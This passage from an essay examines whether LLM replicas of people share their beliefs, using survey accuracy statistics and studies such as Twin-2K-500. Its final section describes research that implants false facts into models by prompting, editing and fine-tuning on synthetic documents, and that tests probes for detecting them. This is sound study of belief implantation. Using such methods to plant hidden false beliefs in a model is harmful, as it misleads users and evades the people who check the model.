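| Replica given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Replica given the interview | 69.4% |
| Replica given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people don't always repeat themselves. Some misread a question, some are unsure and some change their minds. It would be unfair to expect a replica to predict an answer better than the person herself can reproduce it, so researchers often report a normalised accuracy:

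normalised accuracy = (replica's agreement with the person's answers) ÷ (the person's agreement with her own answers later).

The normalised figure for the best replicas in the table is 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or about 92 per cent. The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85 per cent, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cautions that this was also normalised, not the share of answers the replicas got right.

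Normalised accuracy can make a replica seem closer to the person than it is. Always giving the most common answer scores 75 per cent (59.3 ÷ 79.5) without using any information about the person. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency a replica closes. The best replicas close about two thirds of the gap ((72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3)), and the demographic replicas close about a twentieth.

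A replica can agree with a person's recorded answers more often than the person does. Suppose that whenever a survey asks Ruth whether the trains are unreliable, she says yes with probability 0.9, whatever she said last time. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A replica that also says yes with probability 0.9 matches her exactly and will agree with her recorded answer 82 per cent of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 100 per cent. A replica that always says yes is a worse match, but it will agree 90 per cent of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of about 110 per cent.

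When the people in the study answered the same questions again two weeks later, they gave different answers to about a fifth of them. They may have had no settled belief on some of these questions for a replica to share.

### A replica that always says yes

Suppose 80 per cent of people answer yes to some question. A replica that answers yes for everyone will match 80 per cent of them. If people repeat their own answers 90 per cent of the time, its normalised accuracy is 80 ÷ 90, or 89 per cent.

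This score is slightly higher than a well-known result for real replicas. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a survey in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over four rounds so that researchers could build replicas from their answers. Each person spent about two and a half hours on it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives the first replicas' average accuracy as 71.7 per cent, which is about 87.7 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. We can't interpret such a score without knowing what a replica with no personal information would have achieved. The comparison doesn't show that the real replicas were only saying yes, because many of their questions had different distributions of answers.

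A dispositionalist can allow that the replica that always says yes shares some people's beliefs. If it is asked whether the Earth goes round the Sun, keeps its answer when the question is reworded, and draws the right conclusions from it, it may well believe what most people believe. It then shares that belief with the 80 per cent, just as they share it with one another. But it would give the same answer if the company had never heard of them, so it captures nothing that distinguishes one of them from another. It is also wrong about every member of the 20 per cent.

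People share most of their beliefs with nearly everybody else. Ruth believes, for example, that snow is white, that Paris is in France and that people have heads. A general model that had never seen her letters would therefore match her on the great majority of her beliefs. But when a company tells a grieving family that a replica "thinks like" their mother, the family presumably cares about the beliefs she didn't share with nearly everyone.

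### Telling one person from another

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether replicas capture these individual differences. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 survey to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing news articles. They then put the same questions to the people's replicas. The studies covered 164 outcomes.

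They measured accuracy by how close the replica's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the replica answers 6, the replica is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether the replicas of people who gave higher answers also tended to give higher answers.

| What the answers came from | Accuracy | Correlation |
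|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model with a person's full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person's personality, reasoning and spending improved its accuracy by only 0.002 compared with giving it the person's demographic facts alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The extra information raised the correlation to 0.197, which is still low. On average, the replicas' answers were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they copied.

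Replicas can be equally accurate but differ in correlation, because accuracy measures how close their answers are to people's, while correlation measures how well they track differences between people. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate how little control they feel they have, and one answers 2 and the other 4. Replicas given only demographic facts might both answer 3, while replicas given the full records might answer 3 and 5. Every replica is off by one point, but only those given the full records rank the second person above the first.

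The replicas also tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with objectively correct answers, where the people did not. This counts against a match in belief as much as giving an opinion the person doesn't hold. If Ruth wrongly thinks her bank charges nothing for foreign payments, a replica that knows about the fee lacks her belief and has one she doesn't.

These replicas mostly ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers also tried several other models, with modest results at best. Park and colleagues' later replicas did better on a similar comparison. Those given interviews and surveys agreed with the people they copied 73 per cent of the time and with a simulation that had no personal information 64 per cent of the time. For replicas given only demographic facts, the figures were 61 and 75 per cent. Newer models probably explain part of the improvement, but the questions differed too. Park and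 colleagues used a standard survey of attitudes, whereas Peng and colleagues used new studies, whose topics could be far from anything in a person's record. Three of Park's group have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's results in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) fit the idea that the choice of questions matters. They built replicas of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for four decades, and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. The replicas' best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, and their best correlation was 0.59, three times the average that Peng and colleagues found. The replicas did better when prompted with people's actual answers than with a written summary of them.

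Choices that depend on money have proved harder to predict. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used questions from Twin-2K-500 that show a product and its price, such as a box of juice pouches for $9.43, and ask whether the person would buy it. Random guessing would be right half the time. Replicas given a person's full record were right about 57 per cent of the time. Replicas given evidence from seven relevant questions instead, such as whether the person has trouble limiting her spending, were right about 62 per cent of the time. When asked again, people repeated their own answers 85 per cent of the time.

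A set of replicas can also match a population's averages without matching the individual people in it. Wang and colleagues point out that randomly shuffling the replicas' answers among the people would leave the averages and measured effects of an experiment unchanged, even though the answers would no longer be paired with the people they were meant to predict. In the studies they re-examined, replicas reproduced average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

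Average error can hide a similar problem. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions. The models did better for people with middling scores, and their predictions for very high or low scorers often stayed close to the middle. If most people score near the middle, a model that puts everybody there will have a low average error but be wrong about unusual people. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old, but Facebook posts are closer than survey answers to what Ruth's family would have, since few people leave behind 500 completed questionnaire items.

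### What the tests leave out

The evidence so far consists largely of single answers to fixed questions. *Identity from the Outside* calls the survey results a narrow kind of fidelity because they compare recorded answers. Nobody who knew the people well talked to their replicas, and nobody checked over time whether the replicas still matched the people as the people changed.

The surveys also don't ask people why they gave an answer or what they would conclude from it. If Ruth ticks "usually" when asked whether people are to blame for what they do, a replica that ticks the same box matches her answer. But two people can tick the same box for opposite reasons and then judge a particular thief quite differently.

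Surveys record what people say they believe, so a replica that predicted Juliet's answer about racial equality, or Geraldine's about her son, would get a perfect score without capturing the mismatch between their words and behavior that makes their cases difficult.

Researchers can easily test whether a replica keeps its position when challenged, but comparing it with the original person is harder. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked their historical characters "Are you sure?", they could measure whether the model gave way, but they could not put the question to the real people, such as Darwin. With a living person, researchers could raise the same objection with both and compare how much each changed their view. A good replica should be as stubborn or open-minded as the person it copies.

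Park and colleagues' games come closest to testing action. In one, a player decides how much money to give to somebody else, and in another, how much to entrust to a partner who may or may not return it. Each choice is scored from 0 to 1. The replicas built from interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everybody missed by 0.28. When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. So the interviews and surveys, which helped predict attitudes, did not help predict what people did when money was at stake. The researchers suggest that one may learn from interviews which values people express, but not how those values turn into behaviour. The games measure generosity at least as much as belief, but entrusting money to a stranger depends partly on what one believes the stranger will do.

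### Implanted facts

Researchers have run some of the missing tests in a simpler case, where they give a model a single false belief and measure how deeply the model holds it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 claims, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F) and that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The paper compared three methods of giving a model these beliefs, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B.

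The first method was prompting. They had another model write twenty instructions, as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. The second was editing, which changes selected parameters to replace one stated fact with another. For the third, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news stories, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. They then fine-tuned the model on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

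To see whether the model used the belief, the researchers set tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. For the claim about cakes, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. They then tried to talk the model out of the belief by telling it that it had been trained on false information and should answer from common sense, and by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

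Editing did badly on nearly everything. Prompted models used the claim well in related tasks unless it was absurd, but they often abandoned it when challenged. Models fine-tuned on documents used the claim and usually defended it, sometimes trying to persuade the other model. They were less robust when the claim contradicted basic science. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

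Ordinary truth probes of the model's internal activations tended to classify the claims as true after either prompting or fine-tuning. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes specifically to distinguish implanted falsehoods from things the model had learned normally. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible of those implanted by fine-tuning. One probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some implanted claims somewhat like suppositions. The researchers stress, however, that a detectable difference between implanted and normally learned claims need not mean that the model disbelieves the implanted ones.

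The results for prompting suggest that a replica working from records in its prompt may use Ruth's opinion of the trains throughout a conversation but drop it when a user challenges it. Retrieval also puts passages in the prompt, so it probably has the same weakness, although Slocum and colleagues did not test it.

Fine-tuning looks more promising, but training a model on Ruth's letters differs from what the researchers did. Their documents described, from many points of view, a world in which the claim was true, and they found that this variety was a key reason the belief spread to other subjects. Ruth's letters mostly show one person saying that the trains are unreliable. To give the replica her belief about trains, a developer might do better to add invented news reports, timetables and complaints from other passengers.

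Slocum and colleagues studied only isolated factual claims, and they say that connected systems of belief and beliefs about values may be different. Ruth's view of free will is part of a connected system.

A replica may also match a person poorly because it holds a belief too firmly. The fine-tuned models kept their claims even when the second model gave convincing arguments and exposed contradictions, whereas Ruth might have changed her mind. If developers had implanted Dennett's early view of machines this firmly, his replica would have kept defending it against the arguments he later accepted.
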